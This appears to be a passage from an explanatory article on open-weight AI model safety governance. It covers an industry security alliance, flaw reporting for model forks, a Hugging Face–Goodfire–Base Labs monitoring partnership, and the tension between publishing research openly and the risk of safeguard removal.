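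The Linux Foundation, which now houses safetensors, is a founding partner. Its *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* argues that safety depends heavily on the software around a model and that this software should also be open to testing.

The alliance's stated aims concern cyber defence, and it is unclear whether a model that explains how to forge prescriptions would count as a vulnerability. The alliance also seems to lack the developers of some of the largest model families. OpenAI and Google are absent, and Mint describes the members as American and European, which would leave out Alibaba. Members can share a fix for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, but only those companies can add it to the official release.

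If Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face goes through, Nvidia will both lead the alliance and control the site where most forks are published. It could then attach the alliance's flaw reports to affected repositories, or require the repositories' owners to respond to them as a condition of hosting.

In September 2026, Hugging Face joined a smaller research partnership with Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, and Base Labs, the research arm of the AI hosting company Baseten. TecnoAndroid reports that the three plan to develop and publish methods for training, evaluating and monitoring the safety of open-weight models, including after release, when altered versions begin to circulate. Published evaluation methods would be especially useful to fork owners, who have to test every fix on their own model.

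Base Labs' *A note from the lab*, written before the partnership, commits the lab to publishing its research "without exception". Publishing everything would let any fork's owner use the results without asking permission. It could also help people who want to remove safeguards, the risk that led Han and Takahashi to plan a staged release. If the partners develop a safeguard that is easy to reverse once people know how it works, Base Labs will have to choose between keeping its promise and taking a similar precaution.

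Base Labs and Goodfire can only recommend their methods to owners of forks. Hugging Face could require an evaluation before it features a model, and Baseten could refuse to run untested forks for its customers, though a customer with enough hardware could still run them on its own.
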